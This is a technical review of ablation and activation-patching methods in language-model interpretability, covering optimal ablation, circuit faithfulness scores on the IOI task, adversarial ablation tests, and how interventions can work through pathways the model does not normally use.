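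### When no constant is neutral

The optimal gap can also overstate the effect of deleting a component's information, because some components may have no constant value that makes the model's prediction uncertain. Li and Janson give the example of a component that normally conveys strong and exact information.

For example, suppose a single number determines which of three equally common answers a model gives. Each of the number's three usual values gives a different answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. As the number moves from one usual value to the next, probability shifts between two answers while the third stays at 0.01. The best constant lies halfway between two usual values and gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Its gap is 1.89 nats, but the gap would be only 0.99 nats if the model could give each answer a probability of one third, so nearly half of the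 optimal gap is spoofing.

A head's output has 64 numbers per position, so there are probably more ways to choose a compromise constant for it than for a single number. The problem should be worst for components whose output is all-or-nothing.

Li and Janson propose a variant that tests for this kind of choice. The experimenter trains several constants and uses the one that works best for each prompt. In the example with three answers, three constants would reduce the gap to zero, which would support the idea that the component selects one of three options. Because the choice of constant depends on the prompt, this variant is no longer a total ablation and does not measure how much the model's performance drops without the component's information.

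### When the constant helps too much

A trained constant might improve the model's performance in ways unrelated to neutrality, as the value (0, 1) did above. Li and Janson accept that their method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely to happen often if the task is complex enough, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

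That argument is less convincing for IOI. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that compensate when the experimenter ablates the usual name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues cite them as an example of self-repair. Backup heads can also reduce the gap under other kinds of ablation, but only optimal ablation involves searching for the value that makes them compensate most.

A related worry is that training enough constants could in effect teach the model the task. Li and Janson reply that constants add no new computation. To check this, they kept random sets of connections in GPT-2 small and replaced all the others with trained constants. On IOI, the random sets had an average loss of 2.723 nats, compared with 0.176 for a set they had selected for the task. On the Greater-Than task, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. They trained these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000,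 but a smaller test suggested that more training would not help the random sets much.

This is good evidence that constants cannot create the behaviour from arbitrary parts of the model, but they may still help. On IOI, the random sets had a loss of 4.529 nats with mean ablation, and the trained constants removed 40% of it. Some of the improvement may come from less spoofing and some from constants that push the model towards likely answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

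### The constant depends on the task and the loss

A head that signals only that some name occurs twice gets a gap of zero under a constant trained on IOI prompts, just as it does under a mean over those prompts. To detect such a head, an experimenter has to train the constant on a broader set of prompts, and the gap then measures importance for a different task.

The loss function also affects the result. If training rewarded the right answer instead of closeness to the full model, the gap could be negative for heads such as 10.7 and 11.10, which make the correct name less likely.

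Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the full model to get much more information from each prompt. The full model gives a probability for every possible next word, while the text contains only one next word. Li and Janson concede that these probabilities are only a rough guide to real text, since larger models have a prediction loss more than one nat lower than GPT-2's. That inaccuracy matters less when explaining GPT-2 itself.

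### Cost and later use

Zero ablation needs no preparation, and mean ablation needs one pass over a sample of prompts. Optimal ablation needs a training run for each component, and a separate run for each set of components ablated together, because the best constant for one head can change when others are ablated too. Li and Janson's search, which selects connections and trains constants together, takes one to two hours for GPT-2 small on one Nvidia A100 processor. Mueller and colleagues report that optimal ablation takes too long to be practical as models grow.

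In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues therefore used a version that needs less compute. They trained the constants in advance to help the model predict the right answer, then used them in edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing each connection from gradients. The table compares how well this method found circuits with three kinds of replacement. In the first three rows, the score is an error, and 0 would mean that circuits of every size matched the full model. The last row uses a model with a known circuit, and its score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

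| Test | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Trained constants did about as well as means on three of the four tests. Counterfactual values gave the lowest error in the first three rows, which Mueller and colleagues expected because they also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits. The last row compares the ranking directly with the known circuit, and there counterfactual values did slightly worse than both alternatives. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that counterfactual values led in the other rows partly because the evaluation used them too.

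These results only partly test optimal ablation. The constants minimised a different loss. Gradients also predict the effect of small changes best, and a trained constant may be far from the original value. Still, the results show that the benefits on single components may not extend to a version that needs less compute.

Other researchers have adopted optimal ablation only in part. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero ablation but use mean ablation to check their own results. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to turn a trained transformer into a readable program, the reverse of what Tracr does. Its method removes unneeded connections, trains constants to replace them, and trains further constants to simplify the model's rescaling steps.

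That work trains a separate constant for each connection. Li and Janson considered doing this for their own circuits but rejected it because it requires many more parameters and they thought it might increase the model's computational capacity. In a method that extracts programs, a trained constant could activate an otherwise unused mechanism, so that the program produces the right answers but computes them differently from the original model.

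## Testing a whole circuit by ablating everything else

A circuit is a claim that a set of components and connections carries out a task and that the rest of the model hardly matters for it. To test the claim, a researcher leaves the circuit running on the current prompt, replaces the outputs of everything outside it (the complement), and compares the predictions with the full model's. If the claim is right, the two should hardly differ.

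This test needs many replacement values at once. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so the other 118 need replacement values, and the circuit's heads compute with whatever information those values contain. A poor result can mean that the circuit lacks something important or that the replacement values contained misleading information.

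Denoising the circuit, which means restoring its original values in a run on another prompt, is a less strict test than ablating everything else. Miller and colleagues point out that under denoising the original signal can also reach the output through components outside the circuit. Replacing those components' values blocks these routes.

### What a score of zero means

Researchers usually report the result as a normalised faithfulness score:

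faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference. Its value is m(M) for the full model, m(C) when only the circuit C is intact, and m(∅) when the experimenter ablates everything. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

The meaning of 0 therefore depends on how the fully ablated model behaves. Suppose the replacement values come from an opposed partner, a prompt whose correct answer is the original prompt's wrong answer. The fully ablated model then answers exactly as it would on the partner prompt, so a logit difference of +d on the original prompt becomes about −d. If the replacements are instead constants that favour neither answer, the logit difference becomes about 0.

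| Logit difference with the complement ablated | Score with opposed partners | Score with uninformative constants |
|---|---|---|
| +d | 1 | 1 |
| +d/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −d | 0 | −1 |

With opposed partners, a score of 0.5 means that the model is indifferent between the two answers. In the special case where components' effects simply add up, it also means that the circuit contains half of the mechanism. Suppose four components each add 1 to the logit difference, and the circuit contains two of them. Replacing the other two components' outputs with zero gives a logit difference of 2 out of 4, for a score of 0.5. With opposed partners, the two outside components each subtract 1, so the logit difference is 0. The score is (0 + 4)/8, which is again 0.5 because the normalisation cancels the spoofing.

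Transformers are not additive in this way. General damage can also produce a score of 0.5 with opposed partners, as it can in denoising, whereas the same damage would score 0 with uninformative constants.

The definitions in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues fit the opposed case. They use the formula above, with m as the logit difference between the answers to the original and counterfactual prompts. (They subtract the logits in the opposite order, which changes the sign of every term but not the ratio.) They describe a score of 0 as recovering none of the performance relative to the fully ablated model, which is accurate, but that model confidently gives the counterfactual prompt's answer. Li and Subramani, who took their IOI prompts from this benchmark, used partner prompts that swap the two names and so reverse the answer.

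Some of the benchmark's counterfactual prompts keep the original answer. The formula doesn't work for these because the two answers are the same token, so every logit difference is zero.

Other partners change the answer but don't allow a fair comparison between the two answers. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the partner may label its options P to S. A circuit that carries only which letters label the options, and nothing about which option is right, could still strongly prefer the correct letter B to the partner's letter Q, and so might score well above 0.5.

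*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) normalises with means instead. One of its tasks is choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to match the subject. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the mean should favour neither form, so a score of 0 should correspond to almost no preference between them. The paper also reports completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the complement running. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Completeness is useful because a circuit can be perfectly faithful while a second copy of the mechanism sits outside it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to perfect on both.

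### The IOI circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. Subtracting one would have changed the result little, because their replacement values were means over prompts with three unrelated names, which contain no information favoring either of the original two names.

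Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method.

- Resampled values. They took each replacement from a single three-name prompt instead of a mean, and the score fell. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads but not when they ablated connections.
- Connections instead of heads. They replaced every connection outside the circuit, including unlisted ones between two of its heads. The score rose substantially, and at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
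- Token positions. Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the positions where they thought it mattered. When Miller and colleagues ignored positions and treated each component as either in the circuit or out of it everywhere, the score fell.
- Order of names. Prompts in which the repeated name comes second at first mention ("Mary and John … John") and prompts in which it comes first gave systematically different scores.

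The drop under resampling presumably occurs because the replacements disturb how the circuit's heads work. A value from a prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi may also raise the logits of those names, but that alone would leave the gap between the logits of John and Mary unchanged.

The result for connections is less favorable to the circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, so ablating all other connections at the specified positions is the test that best matches their hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than GPT-2 does. Either the missing connections on balance reduce that advantage, or their replacement values increase it. A researcher who checked only whether performance was preserved might consider this a good result, but in both cases the circuit is not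 a faithful copy of GPT-2.

The order of averaging matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores. An invented pair of prompts shows how this happens:

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
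| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 89%, while the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Prompts on which the full model scores the two names almost equally have tiny denominators and can dominate the average of the ratios. In the actual data, a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

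Those extremes reflect division by small numbers more than the circuit's behavior. The spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss, since the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Even with an average near 87%, the circuit does much better or much worse than the model on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

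None of these choices is obviously wrong, so practice varies. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies on six such choices and found that no two had used the same combination.

### Scores that change rank, and errors that disappear

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four IOI circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* using three kinds of replacement, and calculated a separate fully ablated baseline for each. Their paired prompts are neutral partners because they use the same template with three different names. Search algorithms found three of the circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them by gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a mask over them.

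| Circuit | Mean | Paired prompt | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With paired prompts, the Edge Pruning circuit is almost perfect and the circuit found by hand is clearly the worst. With means, the Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 and the circuit found by hand is second best. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores with paired prompts. Even so, the ranking of these circuits depends on which replacement values are used.

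A good average can also hide a systematic failure. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether the circuits make the same mistakes. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Since there are only two candidate names, the circuit must have chosen the correct one on the other 84.8%, so it fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

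Optimal constants lowered agreement on the model's errors to 10.0%. This is unsurprising, because the constants are trained to minimise an average loss, and rare errors contribute little to it. Paired prompts raised agreement on errors to 40.6% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. Some of the extra agreement is probably accidental, since a circuit that chooses the wrong name more often will match more of the model's mistakes. In a related check, Zhang and colleagues found that simply shifting the output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as drawing replacement values from prompts the model gets wrong.

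Restoring omitted parts worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back at particular token positions and selected 63 head-position pairs. On new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The ablation had therefore removed real causes of the model's behaviour with little effect on the usual score.

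### Searching for circuits with each replacement

The replacement also shapes which circuits a search will find. Li and Janson developed a search method, uniform gradient sampling, that works with any of the replacements. It gives every connection a coefficient α and passes on a mixture:

α × (the connection's own value) + (1 − α) × (the replacement)

With α = 1 the connection is intact, and with α = 0 it is fully ablated. The search then repeats three steps:

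1. Draw a coefficient for each connection. Most are 0 or 1, according to the current estimate of the probability that the connection belongs in the circuit, and some lie in between.
2. Run the model, and use the coefficients in between to measure how the loss would change if each of those connections carried slightly more of its own value.
3. Raise or lower the probabilities accordingly, with a penalty for keeping many connections.

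For optimal ablation, the same run also trains the constants. ACDC cannot do this, because it would need new constants for each candidate circuit.

Li and Janson compared the best 1,000-connection circuits they found on IOI using different replacement values. The circuit with optimal constants had a 32% lower loss than the one with counterfactual values, 62% lower than the one with means, and 88% lower than the one with resampled values.

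Two of these three results were almost guaranteed, because the proof that the best constants cannot do worse than means or independently resampled values also applies to any given circuit. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual values, so the 32% figure is more informative. It suggests that even well-matched partner prompts give the circuit some misleading information.

Li and Janson also argue that only optimal ablation makes the circuits researchers had found by hand look close to the best available. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on the Greater-Than task. With the other replacements, the search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-found ones, yet their losses were 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than.

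They take this as support for optimal ablation. Careful manual work probably identified the important components, so a method that scores those circuits poorly is presumably measuring interference from outside them. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-found circuits are nearly right, which such a test should establish. The result could also arise because trained constants can compensate for whatever a circuit lacks. If they help weak circuits more than strong ones, they will narrow the gap between any two.

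The table from Zhang and colleagues suggests that such compensation has limits. The hand-found circuit had a slightly lower faithfulness score with optimal constants (0.906) than with means (0.956). This is consistent with the proof because the constants minimised KL divergence, while the score used logit difference. A smaller loss therefore does not guarantee a better faithfulness score.

Counterfactual values seem to perform better in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, who measured error as the average distance between the faithfulness score and 1 over circuits of ten sizes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.03 for counterfactual values and about 0.3 for both means and optimal constants.

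Random circuits, which provide a baseline for these numbers, had a distance of 0.75. That distance would result if every circuit with up to half of the connections scored 0 and the score then rose linearly to 1 for the full model. A typical random circuit therefore probably gave the partner prompt's answer even with half of GPT-2's connections intact. This suggests that opposed values push strongly toward that answer, since a circuit that had only lost information would be expected to score nearer 0.5.

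The advantage of counterfactual values over means extended beyond GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues compared the two in eleven combinations of model and task, and counterfactual values did better in all of them, though by widely varying amounts. For Gemma-2 2B on IOI, the distance was 0.06 with counterfactual values and 0.25 with means. For Llama-3.1 8B on hard science questions, it was 0.18 and 0.20, respectively.

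Part of this advantage probably comes from the evaluation, which also used counterfactual values. But matching the search to the evaluation does not always work. Measuring the exact effect of each connection with counterfactual values gave a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Perhaps this is because the method is slower and had to use fewer prompts, or because the effects of individual connections are poor predictors of their joint effect.

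The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Li and Janson scored each circuit with the same replacement used to find it, and found that circuits can achieve the lowest loss with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues scored all circuits with opposed evidence, and those chosen to withstand it performed best. Finding each circuit with one replacement and scoring it with all the others would show whether it performs well in general or only when the scoring replacement matches the one used to find it.

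### What survives a change from zero to mean

Some conclusions about circuits depend less on the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani studied five language models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts recur from one prompt to the next) and specific (it matters more for its own task than for others).

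For each prompt, they used gradients to pick the most important 10% of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts picked on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons.

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG, the shared circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the parts picked on a single prompt, compared with 3.9% for circuits of neurons. These percentages are calculated before the final ablation, so the choice between zero and mean ablation cannot affect them.

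The other measurements do depend on that choice. For these, Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself and left the rest of the model running. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, minus its average loss when they ablated other tasks' circuits. They measured both using zeros as replacement values, then repeated the experiments using means over the altered prompts of the task they were testing. RelP is a second gradient-based way of choosing the parts.

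| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, ablating another task's circuit of heads and blocks lowers accuracy on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, whereas neuron circuits are much more task-specific. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

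Zero ablation alone could make all circuits look equally important for every task, because zeroing whole blocks removes constants that every task may need. Circuits of heads and blocks contain many MLP blocks, up to 98.5% of the circuit in one of the Gemma models. Substituting means over the task's own prompts restores most of those constants, but the lack of specificity remained. A likelier reason is that the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

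Individual figures were less stable than the overall pattern. In the same model, the specificity gap for EAP-IG neurons rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points when the ablation used means instead of zeros. In its instruction-tuned version, the necessity of RelP neurons fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Li and Subramani changed only the constant, so values from other prompts or trained constants might give different results, particularly when an experimenter replaces dozens of blocks at once.

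### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

All the tests so far ablate everything outside the circuit at once, which allows errors to cancel. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the logit difference, and two components outside it add 4 and −4. The full model has a logit difference of 1. Zeroing both outside components also gives 1, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though the model's answer depends on those two components cancelling each other. Zeroing only the first would give −3 and reveal the omission.

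The problem is most serious when an algorithm searches for small circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) defends mean ablation for this purpose. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, pruned them to small circuits, and set everything else to its mean. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the parts that receive them, and that such values should then harm performance far more often than they help. They found a partial version of causal scrubbing, the stricter resampling test, much harder to satisfy.

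That is plausible for an arbitrary set of ablations, but a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on small models trained on children's stories, gives an example. In one task, the model had to follow a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" with "she", or with "he" for a male name. The replication then replaced these answers with nonsense, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the nonsense answers with more than 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

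A second experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it mostly did not rely on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that relied on it, and these failed on almost every same-gender prompt.

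These experiments used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits for the same loss. The replication's author now suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 more nodes. The evidence therefore counts most directly against combining zero ablation with a search, but a search can exploit any fixed replacement value.

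In a comment on the replication, a researcher who had seen similar effects proposed a different test:

1. The researcher chooses which parts to keep.
2. An adversary decides, for each remaining part, whether to ablate it or leave it alone. It uses gradients to look for the combination that makes the loss as high as possible.
3. The circuit passes only if the loss stays low.

In the example with 4 and −4, the adversary would ablate the first component and leave the second intact, and the circuit would fail. A circuit passes the test only if it works for every combination of intact and ablated components outside it, so it can't pass by depending on one convenient set of replacements.

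A strict requirement that a circuit's answer hold whichever outside components are ablated can reject good circuits. Suppose a circuit gives a logit difference of 3, and 1,000 components outside it each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Together they normally change the result by only about 0.3. But an adversary can ablate the 500 or so that add 0.01 and leave the others, which lowers the logit difference by about 5 and reverses the answer, even though each component has only a tiny effect.

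The comment suggests making the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts. If the noise in the example varies independently over 100 prompts, a component that hurts on one prompt will help on another, and the adversary's best combination subtracts only about 0.4 on average. Averaging does not cancel the effect of a component that consistently pushes in one direction, so the adversary can still exploit it, as intended.

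*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses the same trade-off for methods that split a network's weights into simpler pieces. If the test requires too little robustness, explanations of separate parts may not combine into an explanation of the whole, but if it requires too much, it excludes explanations that seem valid, because an adversary can exploit interference in circuitry the model isn't using. The paper proposes replacing complete robustness with a practical standard under which failures may not matter if researchers are unlikely to encounter them in the ablations they perform, on the inputs they care about.

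## How later layers respond to a replaced value

Later layers respond to whatever values they receive, including combinations that no text would produce. An adversary can exploit this. An ordinary ablation can also create such a combination by accident, even when the inserted value is one the component often takes.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a circle to show how replacing a value can create a combination that never occurs naturally, even though each value does on its own. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. If an experimenter replaces the second number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r),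 the result is (r, r). By Pythagoras, this point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural state for that class.

Swapping single numbers between pairs of states will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box is the range of each number independent of the others. In a transformer, the ablated output corresponds to the swapped number, and everything the experimenter leaves alone corresponds to the others.

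Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on trained models: adding the difference between two class means, rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a trained subspace. All three moved the model's states measurably away from their natural distribution.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't change that layer's output. A replacement is also harmless if later layers respond only to a number's sign and the replacement keeps that sign.

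A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, a state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. The model answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. One of the units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two:

| State | Numbers | This unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
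| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The unit is therefore inactive on all natural inputs. The experimenter adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit's sum is 0.5, and the model answers A. The experimenter expected this answer, but it was produced by a unit that the model never uses on natural inputs. Adding the same vector to the other class B state also gives A, but through a unit that is active on natural class A inputs. The same intervention can therefore work through a pathway the model normally uses on one prompt and through an unused pathway on another.

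The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a separate context signal to the example. After the intervention, a signal too weak to produce C on any natural input can produce it, so tests run only in contexts without that signal would miss the damage.

A departure can undermine one claim without undermining another. The example is evidence that adding the vector makes the model answer A, but not that the model normally distinguishes A from B in this way.

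Divergence and spoofing are different effects. Almost any replacement moves activations outside their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly, while swapping in another prompt's whole residual stream misleads the model with activations that stay within it. Pernicious divergence can even lower the measured loss. In the earlier example of optimal ablation, the constant (0, 1) reduced the loss to zero by activating a connection that the full model never used.

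### The expected answer through a dormant pathway

Some experiments replace a component's activation along only one direction and keep the rest. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then adds twice the second number to the third. The hidden numbers have different roles:

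- The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output.
- The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always 0.
- The third does the copying.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the experimenter patches in the value from input 5, along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally. The hidden states for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so the patch must raise the sum of the first two numbers from 1 to 5. It adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, although the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

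An MLP block's hidden layer can have many directions that don't affect the block's output. In GPT-2 small, the hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, but the output added to the residual stream has only 768, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in the hidden space have no effect on that output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the layer 8 MLP block on IOI, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The block lies between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use this signal. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction intended to carry this position, and patched it between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. In the table, a drop of 100% would leave the two names tied.

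| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The block's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction trained in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that which affects the MLP or heads downstream | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole hidden activation had almost no effect, and slightly helped the right answer, while replacing only its component along a single direction removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that can affect the output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, so the method can also find directions that the model uses.

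Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They regard the results as facts about how networks spread information over many directions, and argue that the check also rejects sound directions. They apply the check to the third hidden number in the copying network. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

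This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch gives the full effect of 5, but so does patching along the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the sound one. With a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer matters, so the check can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components.

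The two papers disagree about GPT-2 less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same flip rates, about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three shifts of this size would together change the answer. Both groups think the block carries hardly any information about name position. Given the results in the table, experimenters who patch a direction should also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if patching the direction has a much larger effect.

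Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

### Planting pathways to see which tests find them

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building extra pathways into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each pathway responds only when the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways leave normal behavior unchanged, but an intervention can activate them.

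Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing a verb form ("is" or "are") and choosing a pronoun ("he" or "she"). They then reran each intervention with the pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the other prompt's answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

They then tested which measurements could distinguish these cases from genuine successes. The scores below give the chance that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

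| Planted pathway | Distance from nearest natural state | Clamping later neurons | Projecting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their normal range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Every neuron stays in its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states at the patched site was a poor way to distinguish genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 in every model, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

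Their own test reruns the intervention but forces each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the decision depended on activity outside that range, much of the logit difference disappears. The high scores in the first row partly result from the test's design, because clamping neurons that leave this range nearly switches off the planted pathway.

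The second row is the harder test. Only the combination of neuron values is unnatural there, as with the point (r, r) in the circle example, so limits on single neurons often miss it. Projecting each layer's activity onto nearby natural states before clamping helped in several cases, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

Searching for an intervention makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained directions in models with the more visible kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity during training cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Optimal ablation also trains its replacement values, so a similar penalty might help there, though Liu and Chen did not test that method.

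In models without planted pathways, successful interventions were less likely to depend heavily on neurons outside their normal range. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes did so in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost none did in Qwen2.5-7B. Full patches, which replace the whole state at one position, produced no such cases in any model.

Liu and Chen found the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B through a search that excluded the direction found by ordinary training and the site's main directions of variation. When they excluded only one of those main directions, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task appeared to depend on out-of-range activity. Under the same restriction in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes appeared to depend on it.

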